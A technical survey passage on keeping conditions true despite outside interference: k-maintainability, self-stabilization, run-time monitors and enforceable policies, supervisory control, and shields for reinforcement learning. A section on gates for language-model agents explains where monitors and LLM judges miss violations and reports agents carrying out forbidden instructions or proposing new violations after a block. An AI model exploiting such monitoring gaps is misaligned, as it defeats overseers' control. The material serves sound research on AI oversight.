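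## Maintaining a condition that others can break, 2000 to 2011

A compiler such as TCORE can remove every robot action that would open the fire door, but passers-by can still open it, so no plan or policy can guarantee that the door is always shut. The robot needs a policy that responds when someone opens the door, and the user needs a way to specify what response is good enough.

The weaker requirement G F s, "always eventually shut", sets no deadline, and even a robot that does nothing satisfies it if a caretaker keeps shutting the door. In other situations the requirement is too strong. Baral and colleagues give the example of a customer service agent that has to keep its inbox empty. If messages keep arriving faster than the agent can process them, the inbox will never be empty again. Similarly, nobody blames a cleaner for a dirty room if its users keep sending the cleaner away.

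### Counting only the quiet steps

Nakamura and colleagues proposed a requirement called k-maintainability in 2000, and Baral and colleagues developed it further in 2008. It sets a deadline of k steps, but only if nobody interferes during those steps. An exogenous event is a change in the world that the agent did not cause. Call a state good if the condition to be maintained is true in it. The definition has two parts:

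- The *closure* of a policy is the set of all states that the system can reach from its possible starting states if the agent follows the policy and exogenous events occur whenever the model permits them.
- A policy *k-maintains* the condition if, from every state in the closure, the agent passes through a good state within k steps of following the policy without any exogenous event. A state that is already good meets this requirement immediately.

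If an event interrupts a repair, the resulting state is also in the closure, so k uninterrupted steps from there are again enough to complete the repair. If the interruptions never stop, the definition does not guarantee that the repair will finish.

Baral and colleagues illustrate this with two buffers that hold up to three objects each. Objects arrive in the first buffer at unpredictable times. The agent moves them to the second buffer and processes them there, which removes them. In the worst case, both buffers are full. If no new objects arrive, the agent can then empty the first buffer in six steps, by processing three objects to make room and moving three more. Emptying both buffers takes nine steps. If objects keep arriving, no policy can guarantee that the first buffer will ever be empty again. But the agent can always get it back down to two objects, because a full buffer accepts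 no new arrivals while the agent makes room in the second.

Ordinary temporal logic can express the k-step requirement if each state records whether an exogenous event has just produced it. If p means "the door is shut or somebody has just interfered", the formula is G (p ∨ X p ∨ … ∨ X…X p), with k X's in the last term. This is slightly laxer than the definition because the state right after an interference satisfies p, so the count of k steps starts one step late.

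Baral and colleagues showed that a policy can guarantee G F s against all exogenous events even when no policy maintains s, correcting Nakamura and colleagues, who had believed otherwise. For example, suppose s means that the door is shut, and only a caretaker can shut it and always does. Then G F s is true, but the robot cannot shut the door itself in any number of steps without exogenous events.

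### The robot and the fire door

In this version of the example, moves always succeed and the moves into B are removed. The table gives a policy for the states where the door is open.

| Robot's position | Action | Quiet steps until the door is shut |
|---|---|---|
| A | shut the door | 1 |
| C | move to A | 2 |
| D | move to C | 3 |

This policy 3-maintains the shut door. While the door is shut, the robot can continue its delivery, going from A to C to D. Avoiding B does not lengthen the repair, because the route back through B is no shorter.

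If passers-by can only open the door, they cannot interrupt a repair, since the door is already open. The robot therefore shuts it within three steps whatever they do. If they can also push the robot from A back to C, they might do so every time it reaches A, and the door would stay open forever. No policy can then guarantee G F s. The policy in the table still 3-maintains the condition, because a push only puts the robot in C, where it needs two steps without interference to shut the door.

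Nakamura and colleagues also defined a version that tolerates some interference. A condition is (k, l)-supportable if some policy restores it within k transitions whenever at most l of those transitions are exogenous. Each push adds two transitions, the push itself and the robot's move back to A. The shut door is therefore (5, 1)-supportable, and (7, 2)-supportable if people may push the robot twice.

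Designers can sometimes limit the interference instead. Nakamura and colleagues discuss databases in which an outside update can violate a consistency rule, such as the rule that every employee's department must exist. Automatic rules then change the data until they are consistent again. If each repair takes at most k steps of t seconds each, the database can accept one outside update every k · t seconds and finish each repair before the next update.

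### Computing a policy

The algorithm from 2000 searches forward. For each state it encounters, it finds a shortest path to a good state, adopts the first action of that path, and adds the states that this action or an exogenous event could produce. If one of them has no path to a good state, the algorithm reports failure, even though a different choice might have worked. Suppose the robot may enter B, but passers-by can lock it in there. When the door is open and the robot is at D, the routes through B and C are equally short. If the algorithm chooses B, it later reaches the state "locked in B" and reports failure.

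The later algorithm of Baral and colleagues finds a policy whenever one exists. It works out which states are hopeless before it chooses any actions. Let fail(x, i) mean that the agent cannot be sure of reaching a good state from x within i quiet steps. The algorithm applies four rules until they yield nothing new:

1. If x is not good, then fail(x, 0).
2. If x is not good and every action available in x has a possible outcome y with fail(y, i − 1), then fail(x, i).
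3. If an exogenous event can lead from x to a state y with fail(y, k), then fail(x, k).
4. If fail(x, i + 1), then fail(x, i).

If fail(x, k) is true for a starting state x, no policy exists. Otherwise, in each state that is not good, the agent takes an action with the lowest guaranteed number of steps.

With k = 2, the state "at D with the door open" fails because the repair takes three steps. The state "at D with the door shut" also fails by the third rule, because somebody may open the door. The robot can safely go only as far as C.

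Each of these rules can be written in Horn form, meaning it derives a single fact from other facts joined by "and". Checking whether an arbitrary logical formula can be true is NP-complete, but for Horn rules a computer can do this by applying the rules repeatedly. The running time is proportional to k times the size of the system's description.

Baral and colleagues also wrote the rules as a logic program for DLV, a solver that computes the sets of facts consistent with a program. The program is the same for every problem, and the user supplies facts about the states, the actions, the exogenous events and k. Each solution contains a policy. For the two buffers with k = 6, DLV returned 13 solutions, including one whose policy covers all twelve states in which the first buffer is not empty.

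Listing every state may be impractical, since 30 yes-or-no conditions give more than a billion states. The table shows how hard it is to decide whether a suitable policy exists, first when the input lists every state and then when it describes states by conditions, as STRIPS does.

| Setting | States listed | States described by conditions |
|---|---|---|
| With exogenous events | P-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
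| No exogenous events, uncertain outcomes | P-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| No exogenous events, certain outcomes | NL-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| No exogenous events, fixed k | solvable in logarithmic memory | co-NP-complete |

P is the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. Its hardest members, the P-complete problems, probably gain little from parallel computers. NL is a class inside P whose problems need very little memory. EXPTIME-complete problems provably take exponential time in the worst case.

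The first row applies even if k is 1, every action's outcome is certain and there is only one kind of exogenous event. Exogenous events can imitate uncertain outcomes and divide a long repair into one-step pieces, so a small k does not make the problem easier. Without exogenous events, and with certain outcomes, the problem is as hard as ordinary STRIPS planning.

### Self-stabilization

Distributed systems researchers had worked with a similar idea since 1974, when Edsger Dijkstra introduced self-stabilization. He considered a network of machines, each of which can read only its own state and its neighbours' states. Some states of the whole network are "legitimate", for example those in which no two machines are using the same resource at once. The network is self-stabilizing if it reaches a legitimate state after finitely many moves, whatever state it starts in and whichever of the possible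 moves happen. Every move from a legitimate state must also lead to a legitimate state.

Baral and colleagues regard this as essentially the same as maintainability with some finite k when every state is a possible starting state. Dijkstra's definition does not need to mention faults separately, because a fault can only put the network into some state, and the network recovers from every state. Arora and Gouda's later definition of fault tolerance is closer to k-maintainability. It lists the possible faults and requires recovery only from the states they can lead to.

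Researchers in this field usually invent a protocol by hand and then prove that it stabilizes, whereas the algorithm of Baral and colleagues constructs the policy automatically. But each action in that policy depends on the complete state of the system, so a machine that can observe only its neighbours could not follow it. Baral and colleagues left constructing policies for such machines to future research.

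### Goals about what the agent could do

A user may care about what the robot can still do as well as what it does. Expressing such goals requires a branching-time logic such as computation tree logic (CTL), which attaches a quantifier to each temporal operator, A for "on all trajectories" or E for "on at least one". For example, AG EF s means that from every reachable state, the door is shut at some point on at least one trajectory. In 2001, Pistore and Traverso used CTL to express goals for planning with actions that have several possible outcomes.

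In *Applying the Mu-Calculus in Planning and Reasoning about Action*, Singh argues that these quantifiers fit poorly when an agent shares the world with others. Requiring success on all trajectories is too strong, because even a good action can be followed by bad ones, while requiring it on some trajectory is too weak, because a bad action may succeed by luck. AG EF s also doesn't specify whether the robot or somebody else will shut the door. It can be false because the robot could get stuck through a foolish action, even if it has a policy that avoids this.

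What matters is whether the agent has an action that works whatever the others do, then another such action in the resulting state, and so on. Singh expresses this in the mu-calculus, a logic that can define a set of states in terms of itself. Write C X for the states in which the agent has an action that is certain to lead into the set X. Leaving out Singh's further conditions on what the agent knows, the two basic goals are:

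- The agent can *achieve* p from the states in the smallest set X that satisfies X = p ∨ C X. Either p is already true, or some action is certain to lead to a state from which the agent can achieve p.
- The agent can *maintain* p from the states in the largest set X that satisfies X = p ∧ C X. Here p is true now, and some action is certain to lead to a state from which the agent can still maintain p.

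An algorithm can compute the second set by starting with all states in which p is true and repeatedly removing those in which every action might lead outside the set, until nothing changes. If p is "not in B" in the version where C slopes, the starting set is A, C and D. C is removed because any action there might move the robot to B. A and D remain because the robot can wait in either forever.

Singh's goals can also be nested, as in "achieve a state where the agent can maintain a condition". A robot in C cannot guarantee that it will stay out of B, but it can guarantee that it will reach a state from which it can stay out. It tries to move to A, and if it slides into B instead, it moves to A from there. LTL cannot express this goal because it concerns an ability that the robot will have at A and may never use.

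Maintenance in Singh's sense is stricter than k-maintainability. The condition has to be true throughout, so the robot cannot maintain a shut door that passers-by can open. If the door is open at the start, the robot must achieve the condition before it can maintain it.

### Properties that must hold after the plan ends

Sometimes the agent can act only at the beginning. For example, an engineer may configure a power grid or a network of water pipes but have no control over what happens once it is running. In *Learning in Planning with Temporally Extended Goals and Uncontrollable Events*, Ciré and Botea look for a plan that reaches a state from which every possible sequence of events satisfies an LTL formula. In PDDL3, by contrast, "always" covers only the states of the plan itself.

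Suppose the door must stay shut after the robot has finished and been switched off. If people can open the door afterwards, the robot would have to shut it and also ensure that no later event opens it, for example by disabling an automatic opener.

Ciré and Botea's system alternates between planning and checking. The planner proposes a final state, and a model checker, a program that tests a temporal formula against all possible runs, looks for a sequence of events that violates the goal. If it finds one, the system works out which conditions in the proposed state were enough to cause the violation and rejects every later state with the same conditions without another check. In their factory test problems, for example, connecting a dirty machine to two particular raw materials might break the machine. Once the system finds this, it ignores all configurations with that combination, however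 the other machines are connected. The planner also uses what it has learned to steer its search towards states that might be acceptable.

They generated 350 such problems, with four stores of raw material and between four and ten machines. A typical goal was to make certain products eventually without ever breaking a machine. Learning greatly reduced the planning effort and the number of checks. The method suits systems whose configuration restricts what can go wrong later. It doesn't help with a door that people must be able to open, because that requires an agent that stays and responds.

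### Reacting to a break and preventing one

Agent programming languages let a developer write software in terms of an agent's beliefs, goals and plans. In these languages, a maintenance goal usually stays in force while the agent does other things, and the developer has to decide when the goal should lead to action. *On proactivity and maintenance goals* (Duff, Harland and Thangarajah, 2006) distinguishes reactive maintenance goals, where the agent repairs a violation, from proactive ones, where it predicts a violation and prevents it.

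*Rich Goal Types in Agent Programming* (Dastani, van Riemsdijk and Winikoff, 2011) describes a personal assistant program that must repair some conditions after they are broken and keep others from being broken at all. If an important participant drops out of a meeting it has booked, the assistant negotiates a new time. It must also make sure that nobody books travel before the budget is approved. This requires holding back the booking in advance, because rescheduling the meeting would not undo a premature purchase.

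The first goal is F (m ∧ (a U o)), where m means the meeting is scheduled, a means the participants are available, and o means the meeting takes place. If somebody drops out on Tuesday and the assistant finds a new time on Wednesday, the formula can still be true, because F ("eventually") may refer to Wednesday. The second goal is (¬t) U b, where t means someone books travel and b means the budget is approved.

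Dastani and colleagues translate such formulas into simpler goals that existing agent languages already support. For a goal of the form "achieve m and a, then maintain a until o", the agent proceeds as follows:

1. If it believes that m and a are both true, it replaces the whole goal with "maintain a until o".
2. Otherwise, it suspends the goal and adopts "achieve m and a".
3. When it comes to believe that m and a are true, it reactivates the suspended goal and returns to the first step.

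They prove that the resulting behaviour satisfies the formula, assuming a maintain goal is never violated once adopted. The assistant can ensure this for its own travel bookings but not for other people's diaries. When a participant drops out after the first step, the original goal is already gone, so renegotiating still requires a reactive goal.

*Maintenance of Social Commitments in Multiagent Systems* combines the two behaviours in one goal. If the agent believes the condition is false, it adopts a new goal to restore the condition. A separate lookahead mechanism, which the agent's designer supplies, detects when the condition will become false unless the agent acts.

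If the fire door must never be open for more than two steps, the robot needs lookahead even though it cannot stop passers-by from opening the door. While it is still in C and the door is shut, it must recognise that D is too far away.

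## What a run-time monitor can enforce, 2000 to 2026

A planner keeps the robot out of B by choosing actions that never lead there, so it must control the robot and have a description of its actions. If the robot instead runs a program that nobody can read or change, its owner can still put a monitor between the program and the motors. A monitor is a program that watches a run and may block or alter its actions. It doesn't need a plan, but it has to decide about each action just before the robot takes it.

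### Monitors that can only halt a run

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider asked which rules a run-time monitor can enforce if it can only stop the program it watches. Firewalls and operating-system access controls are roughly this kind of monitor. They see each step just before it happens and have no information about what the program will do later. Security researchers call the rules a monitor enforces "policies", which is a different sense from a policy that chooses actions.

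Schneider concluded that these monitors can enforce only safety properties. His argument has three steps:

1. The monitor sees a single run, so each run must satisfy or violate the rule on its own.
2. If a finite run violates the rule, every continuation of it must count as a violation too. The program might stop at any moment, so the monitor cannot let a violation pass in the hope that later steps will put it right.
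3. If a run violates the rule, some finite beginning of it must already do so, because the monitor has to step in after finitely many steps or not at all.

Together, the last two requirements mean that every violation has a bad prefix, so the rule is a safety property.

The requirement about single runs excludes some important rules. Suppose nobody should be able to work out a secret number x from a published number y. Whether y reveals x depends on what y would have been for other values of x, and a single run does not contain that information. A monitor can enforce only a stricter rule, such as one against publishing anything after the program has read x.

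The requirement about continuations depends on what information the monitor has and what it can do. If it could analyse the program and prove that a temporary violation would always end, it could safely allow the violation. Schneider excluded such monitors by definition and left open how much more they could enforce. He also assumed that a monitor cannot hold an action back and release it later, but other researchers soon dropped this assumption.

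The requirement that a violation appear after finitely many steps is harder to avoid, because a monitor that allows every step of a run has allowed the whole run, even if the run never ends.

The converse of Schneider's result is false, since some safety properties are unenforceable. For example, a monitor can't enforce a rule that no user may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. It can detect a violation as soon as the time is up but can't prevent one, because halting the program doesn't stop the clock. If the limit counts the program's steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it by halting the program in time, although the user still doesn't get the resource. Similarly, a monitor could enforce "the fire door is never open for more than k of the robot's steps" by switching the robot off while the door is open. This satisfies the rule because Schneider evaluates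 the interrupted run only up to the halt. Under the older convention of repeating the final state forever, the run would violate the rule.

To enforce a safety property, the monitor runs a security automaton alongside the program. For the rule "send no messages after reading a file", the automaton has two states, "no file read" and "file read". The "file read" state has no transition for sending, so the monitor halts the program if it tries to send a message. Another of Schneider's automata bars a seller who has taken payment from doing anything except delivering the service. It still allows the seller to do nothing, and a rule that guaranteed delivery would not be a safety property.

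### Holding actions back

In *Edit automata*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) described monitors that can also suppress a program's actions and insert actions of their own. That article covered only programs that eventually stop. The same researchers extended the theory to endless runs in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005).

They require a monitor to be *sound*, meaning that every run it outputs obeys the rule, and *transparent*, meaning that it leaves unchanged every run that already obeys the rule. Without the transparency requirement, a monitor could enforce almost any rule by blocking everything.

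An edit automaton gets its power from its ability to suppress a potentially illegal action while the program continues as if the action had happened. Once later actions make the whole sequence legal, the automaton inserts all the suppressed actions in their original order. Databases handle transactions in much the same way.

This method works for what Ligatti and colleagues call renewal properties, in which an endless run is valid exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings are valid. The monitor releases the actions it is holding each time the run so far is valid, so it eventually releases every action of a valid endless run. If the endless run is invalid, the monitor releases only its longest valid beginning and holds the rest forever.

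Every safety property is a renewal property, but some renewal properties are not safety properties. Under one such rule, a user obtains credentials any number of times and then logs in, and may repeat this sequence, but may never log in as the system's administrator. A run that has only obtained credentials is not yet valid but can become so, so the rule is not a safety property. A run with an administrator login can never become valid, so the rule is not a liveness property either. An edit automaton can enforce the rule by holding the requests for credentials until the user logs in.

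The rule "every opened file must eventually be closed" is harder to enforce. If the program uses one file, the monitor can hold the opening until the closing arrives. But a program with two files might always open one before closing the other. Each file is eventually closed, so the endless run is valid, but after the first step at least one file is always open. The monitor would hold everything back forever, so it would no longer be transparent.

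A monitor that pretends an action has happened must also be able to delay the real one. It can't hold back an email and then see how the program handles the reply, because no reply will come. It cannot safely delay an action whose effect depends on the time, and it may be unable to insert one that needs a secret key. The same problem arises for the robot in the version where C slopes. If the monitor holds back "move to C" and reports success, it has to invent what the robot would have found there, although in reality the next action might send the robot sliding into B.

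### Events that nobody can prevent

A halting monitor may also be unable to prevent some of the events it observes. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2013) divides events into controllable ones, which the monitor can prevent by ending the run, and ones it can only observe. Clock ticks and component failures are only observable.

They compare two rules with a limit of three time units:

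- *After a failure, nobody may log in for three time units.* The monitor can't prevent the failure, but it sees it and can stop any login until enough ticks have passed. This rule is enforceable.
- *Every request must lead to a delivery within three time units.* After a request and three ticks, the run still obeys the rule, because the delivery may come before the next tick. A transparent monitor must therefore let it continue. If the fourth tick comes first, it completes a violation, and the monitor can't prevent a tick. This rule is unenforceable.

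Both rules are safety properties in the ordinary sense, so Basin and colleagues strengthen the definition to require that every violation have a bad prefix ending in a controllable event. Schneider had given only necessary conditions for enforceability, but they prove that a rule is enforceable exactly when it meets this stronger definition, the empty run obeys the rule, and a computer can decide whether any given finite run is the beginning of a permitted one.

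An example is G ¬b, the rule that the robot never enters B. If moves always succeed, every violation ends with a move into B, which the monitor can block. If C slopes, a violation may instead end with a slide into B, which it cannot block. Just before the slide, the run is not yet a bad prefix, so no sound and transparent monitor exists. Keeping the robot at A would prevent the slide, but also every delivery that would have succeeded.

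An algorithm can check whether a rule is enforceable if a finite automaton describes the rule. This problem is PSPACE-complete, like STRIPS planning. For rules in temporal logic with numerical deadlines, it is EXPSPACE-complete. Checking can then take memory exponential in the rule's length, because a deadline of a million ticks takes only a few digits to write. Some rules need an automaton with an unlimited stack, such as the rule that a system must undo all its steps in reverse order after a failure. No algorithm can decide whether such rules are enforceable in every case.

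### The least restrictive supervisor

When a monitor cannot enforce a rule, a designer may want to replace it with an enforceable rule that is stricter, but only as much as necessary. Control engineers had already solved this problem. *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* (Ramadge and Wonham, 1987) studies a process that generates events and a supervisor that can disable some of them. The supervisor cannot disable the others, called uncontrollable events, and it cannot force any event to happen.

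A set of runs is controllable if no uncontrollable event can lead out of it. Ramadge and Wonham reduce the search for a supervisor to finding the largest controllable set inside the set of legal runs. A largest one exists because merging controllable sets gives another controllable set. If two supervisors are safe, so is a third that permits every run either of them permits. The first or second also permits any run the third permits, so an uncontrollable event after that run still leads to a legal run. Merging all safe supervisors in this way gives the least restrictive one. Designers of shields for learned policies later also aimed to be as unrestrictive as safety allows.

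For the robot on the slope, the least restrictive supervisor permits only positions A and D, the same positions from which Singh's agent could maintain "not in B". A robot that starts at A must therefore wait there. Supervisory control produces this stricter rule in a case where Basin and colleagues would report that no transparent monitor exists.

Ramadge and Wonham, in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (1989), describe a machine that can be idle, working or broken. If the supervisor can refuse to start the machine but can't prevent a breakdown, it can enforce "never broken" only by never starting the machine. To expose such useless solutions, designers can mark the states that represent finished work. A system is nonblocking if it can always reach a marked state. If D is the only marked state, the robot on the slope has no supervisor that is both safe and nonblocking.

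Computing a supervisor takes time polynomial in the number of states, but that number can grow exponentially with the number of parts in the system. If each user of a shared resource can be idle, requesting it or using it, two users have nine joint states and ten users have 59,049.

### Gates before irreversible actions

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) returned to Schneider's question for language models that send email or move money through software tools. Before each proposed action takes effect, a monitor called a gate allows it, blocks it or substitutes another. A blocked action has no outside effect, and the agent may then propose something else. Nobody can take back an action once the gate has allowed it.

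Ray's first theorem concerns a gate that correctly receives every fact the rule refers to. A sound and transparent gate exists for a rule exactly when the rule is a safety property and the gate can recognize its good prefixes, the beginnings that some continuation could still make acceptable. (The theorem leaves aside rules that no run can satisfy.)

If a rule is a safety property, the gate can enforce it by tracking the actions that have taken effect and refusing any action that would complete a bad prefix. Conversely, suppose a rule is not a safety property. Then some run x violates it without having a bad prefix, so for every t, the first t actions of x are also the first t actions of some acceptable run. Those actions don't distinguish the two runs, so transparency requires the gate to allow all of them. Since this is true for every t, the gate allows the whole of x and is not sound,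 even if it decides at random.

Take the rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. No finite run is a bad prefix, because a confirmation could always come next. When the agent proposes its first payment, the gate has two options:

- It allows the payment. If the agent never confirms, the run violates the rule, and the gate can't retrieve the money.
- It blocks the payment. If the agent was about to confirm, the gate has altered a run that obeyed the rule.

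Substitution doesn't rescue the gate. A different action would alter the acceptable run, and an equivalent payment would be just as irreversible.

An edit automaton can enforce the rule by holding each payment until the confirmation arrives, as long as the payment can wait and the confirmation does not depend on the payment being made. In Ray's version, one confirmation covers all earlier payments. If each payment needed its own confirmation and payments could overlap, a monitor that had to preserve the order of actions would face the same difficulty as with the two open files.

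A designer who has only a gate can change the rule. "No payment without an earlier confirmation" and "after a payment, the next action must be a confirmation" are both safety properties, so the gate can enforce them. Under the second rule, however, an agent that pays but never confirms gets stuck, like Schneider's seller.

Recognizing good prefixes may require memory. To enforce a daily limit on transfers to each recipient, the gate needs a running total for each recipient and day. A designer may also want to check in advance whether a rule can ever forbid anything. Ray shows that no algorithm can always answer this for rules with two counters that can increase, decrease and be tested for zero. The problem is in PSPACE for a restricted class of rules, including transfer limits, in which totals only grow.

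### When the judge can be wrong

Some rules depend on facts that no program can establish with certainty, such as whether an email contains personal data. The gate then relies on a judge, often another language model, to score each proposal. The judge can miss a violation or cause the gate to block a permitted action.

Suppose a judge rates emails as low, medium or high risk, with these frequencies:

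| Rating | Emails that break the rule | Permitted emails |
|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 10% |
| Medium | 30% | 20% |
| Low | 10% | 70% |

If the gate blocks only emails rated high, it misses 40% of violations and blocks 10% of permitted emails. If it also blocks emails rated medium, it misses 10% of violations and blocks 30% of permitted emails. It has to block every email to miss no violations. It can achieve error rates between those of the first two policies by blocking all emails rated high and a random share of those rated medium.

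Ray applies the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical statistical result, to show that no gate using the same ratings can do better. The best gate starts by blocking the rating with the highest ratio of frequency among violations to frequency among permitted actions. Here that ratio is 6 to 1 for high and 1.5 to 1 for medium. A badly designed gate can still reduce one error without increasing the other, but an optimal gate can miss fewer violations only by blocking more permitted actions. More judges help only if they add new information. The result assumes that blocking does not affect what the agent proposes.

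Small error rates add up over a long task. If an agent proposes 20 violations and the gate has an independent 5% chance of missing each one, there is a 64% chance that at least one gets through.

Ray also describes a way to choose the blocking threshold from examples of known violations, so that the average risk stays below a target. The guarantee holds only if later violations statistically resemble the examples. Ray tested 23 judges on 97 ordinary instructions and 35 that counted as violations. With a target of at most 5% missed, the method blocked everything for every judge, because each half used for calibration had only 17 or 18 violations and the method needs at least 19 to certify 5%, even if the judge catches them all. With a target of 10%, the judge Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of violations and blocked 78% of permitted instructions.

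Blocking can also change what the agent does next. Ray constructs two systems that behave identically until the monitor blocks an action. Then one stops safely and the other proposes a new violation. No amount of data from unblocked runs can distinguish them, so a designer has to test the agent with blocking turned on.

In such a test, a small language model was the agent in 949 runs, and an even smaller one was the judge. The gate reduced the runs in which the agent carried out a forbidden instruction from 45 to 4. It also blocked 78% of the agent's calls, and task completion fell from 25% to 18% of runs. In a separate comparison of 389 tasks with and without the gate, the gate prevented 34 violations, but 5 others occurred only when it was active.

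## Shields for learned policies, 2015 to 2018

If a traffic light controller is about to show green to both roads, halting it is a poor response because drivers still need a signal. An edit automaton also cannot hold the signal back until it reads what comes next. In *Shield Synthesis* (2015), Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues designed a monitor for such systems, which they called a shield. At each step, the shield reads the controller's inputs and outputs and replaces any wrong output in that same step.

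They had hardware in mind. A designer may be unable to prove that a large circuit obeys its rules, or may have bought part of it from a company that keeps the source code secret. Computers can also generate a correct circuit from a specification, but the specification then has to be complete, and writing it can be as hard as designing the circuit. A shield needs only the few rules that are critical. It has to meet two requirements:

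- *Correctness.* The circuit and the shield together obey the rules, whatever the circuit does.
- *Minimum interference.* The shield changes an output only when it must, and as little as possible.

The second requirement goes further than transparency, which protects only runs that already obey the rules.

### Two shields for a traffic light

Correct shields can differ in how much they interfere. *Shield synthesis* (Könighofer, Alshiekh and colleagues, 2017) gives an example of traffic lights where two roads cross, with two rules. The lights must never be green for both roads at once, and both must be red for at least one step before green passes from one road to the other. In the table, the controller breaks the first rule in step 2.

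| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | both red | both green | first road green | first road green | both red |
| Shield A | both red | second road green | both red | first road green | both red |
| Shield B | both red | both red | first road green | first road green | both red |

Shield A gives the second road a green light, so it has to override the controller again in step 3, when the controller selects green for the first road. Shield B sets both lights to red and can return control one step later.

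Bloem and colleagues call a shield k-stabilizing if it deviates from the controller's output for at most k consecutive steps after the controller makes a mistake. Shield B achieves k = 1. If the controller makes a second mistake during a longer recovery, the shield still enforces the rules but is no longer designed to keep its changes small. Some rules allow no finite k because a single mistake can force the shield to deviate from the controller's output permanently.

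To test a shield, Bloem and colleagues put two bugs into an existing traffic light controller. One switched the green light directly from one road to the other if the last car left at a rare moment. The other left one road green when an emergency vehicle approached. In a run of 15 steps that triggered both bugs, the shield changed two outputs and left the other 13 unchanged.

Like a monitor that can only halt a run, a shield of this kind cannot enforce a liveness property. According to the 2017 article, the shield would postpone intervening forever because it must interfere as little as possible.

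### From a rule to a list of allowed actions

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually learns a policy that earns more reward. Some of the actions it tries may be harmful. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2018) adapted shields to such agents so that they obey a rule both during and after training.

Their main example is a hot water tank that holds 100 litres. The agent opens and closes the inflow valve and should learn to use as little heating energy as possible. Energy use depends on the water level in an unknown way, but the limits of the tank are known. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in while the valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds.

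"Keep the level within bounds" could be a maintenance goal that lets the agent correct the level after it has gone wrong. Alshiekh and colleagues make it a safety property instead, G (level > 0) ∧ G (level < 100). Any run in which the tank overflows has a bad prefix that ends at that moment. The rule about the valve is a safety property too. One half of it is

G ((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)),

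and the other half swaps "open" and "close".

They construct the shield in five steps:

1. *Safety automaton.* Translate the rules into an automaton that enters an error state when a run breaks them. Here it has six other states, which record whether the valve is open or closed and whether it has been so for one, two or at least three seconds.
2. *Abstract model of the environment.* Describe what the environment might do, without probabilities. The model of the tank divides the level into 100 ranges of one litre. With the valve open, the level may rise by 0 to 2 litres per second, and with the valve closed it may fall by 0 to 1. The model omits energy, which has no bearing on safety. It may include behaviour that never occurs but must not leave out any that does.
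3. *Product game.* Combine the two into a game between the environment, which chooses the next observation, and the agent, which chooses the next action. The agent loses if the automaton enters its error state. The tank's game has 602 states: 6 × 100 combinations, the error state, and one state for behaviour that the model rules out. The agent counts as having won if the game enters this last state, so the shield guarantees nothing once the model has proved wrong.
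4. *Winning region.* Find all states from which the agent can avoid the error state forever, whatever the environment does.
5. *Allowed actions.* In each state, allow exactly the actions that are certain to lead to another state in the winning region.

The resulting shield prevents the agent from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because the valve would have to stay open for three seconds, during which up to 6 litres could flow in and none flow out. Similarly, once the shield has opened the valve because the level was low, it keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres, since the tank could lose 3 litres after the valve closes before the agent may open it again. Both thresholds are computed by solving the game and do not appear in the rules.

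The same construction fails for the rule "the fire door is always shut". Passers-by can open the door in a single step, so the winning region is empty. The construction works for the tank because the level changes slowly enough for the valve to respond. A rule with a deadline also gives the robot time to respond. If the limit is two steps and moves always succeed, the shield blocks every move to D, a position that the algorithm of Baral and colleagues also ruled out.

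### The winning region on the sloping floor

The robot in the version where C slopes must stay out of B. The model leaves out the probability of 0.1 and records only that a slide may happen. Ignoring the fire door, these are the robot's options outside B:

| Position | Action | Possible next positions |
|---|---|---|
| A | wait | A |
| A | move to B | B |
| A | move to C | C |
| C | wait | C or B |
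| C | move to A | A or B |
| C | move to D | D or B |
| D | wait | D |
| D | move to B | B |
| D | move to C | C |

Let W₀ be the set of positions that do not break the rule. Each later set keeps only the positions from which the robot can be sure of staying in the previous set:

Wᵢ₊₁ = {x ∈ Wᵢ : some action in x has all its possible outcomes in Wᵢ}.

The computation goes as follows:

- W₀ = {A, C, D}, since being in B violates the rule.
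- W₁ = {A, D}. Every action in C might end in B, so C drops out. A and D remain because the robot can wait in either.
- W₂ = {A, D}. Nothing has changed, so the algorithm stops.

A set that no longer changes is called a fixed point, and this one, containing A and D, is the winning region. The shield allows only actions that are certain to end in A or D. This rules out moving to C, so a robot at A or D may only wait. Ramadge and Wonham's least restrictive supervisor permits the same positions.

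In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) describe the computation starting from the set of unsafe states instead. They repeatedly add every state from which the environment can force the agent into the set, whichever action the agent takes. B enters the set first, then C, and then the set stops growing.

The shield always leaves the agent an option, because every state in the winning region has at least one allowed action. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that it blocks no more than it has to, given the model. Each action it blocks would, in some environment consistent with the model, create a risk of violation that no later choice could remove. The real environment may be safer than that. If the floor in C turned out to be level, for example, the shield would still keep the robot at A.

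### Why looking one step ahead is too little

A simpler monitor could block only actions that might lead into B immediately. At A, it would block the move to B and allow the move to C, which cannot end in B. But once the robot is in C, every action might lead into B. Rejecting them all would not help, because the robot would still be on the slope, where even waiting might take it into B. Alshiekh and colleagues make the same point with a car that is heading for a cliff and has to brake long before it reaches the edge.

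The preconditions that TCORE derives by regression also check only one step ahead, which is enough for a planner. If its search reaches a dead end, the planner tries another branch without having executed any action, and the plan it returns respects the constraint through its last step. A shield intervenes while the robot is acting, so it cannot undo an earlier move. It also can't assume that the policy has looked ahead. Early in training, a learning agent chooses many of its actions at random, so the shield has to be safe for every sequence of actions it allows. The lookahead therefore has to be part of computing the shield.

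A shield can still allow moves that a good planner would avoid. In the earlier example, it allows the move into cell E because E belongs to the winning region, even though E is a dead end for the delivery. To prevent such moves, a user can forbid all states from which D is unreachable. According to Könighofer and colleagues' 2025 article, a shield of this kind can ensure a liveness property under some assumptions, for example that the agent never entirely stops trying random actions.

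### Before the learner or after it

The 2018 paper covers only shields placed after the learner, but a longer 2017 version, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, also describes shields placed before it.

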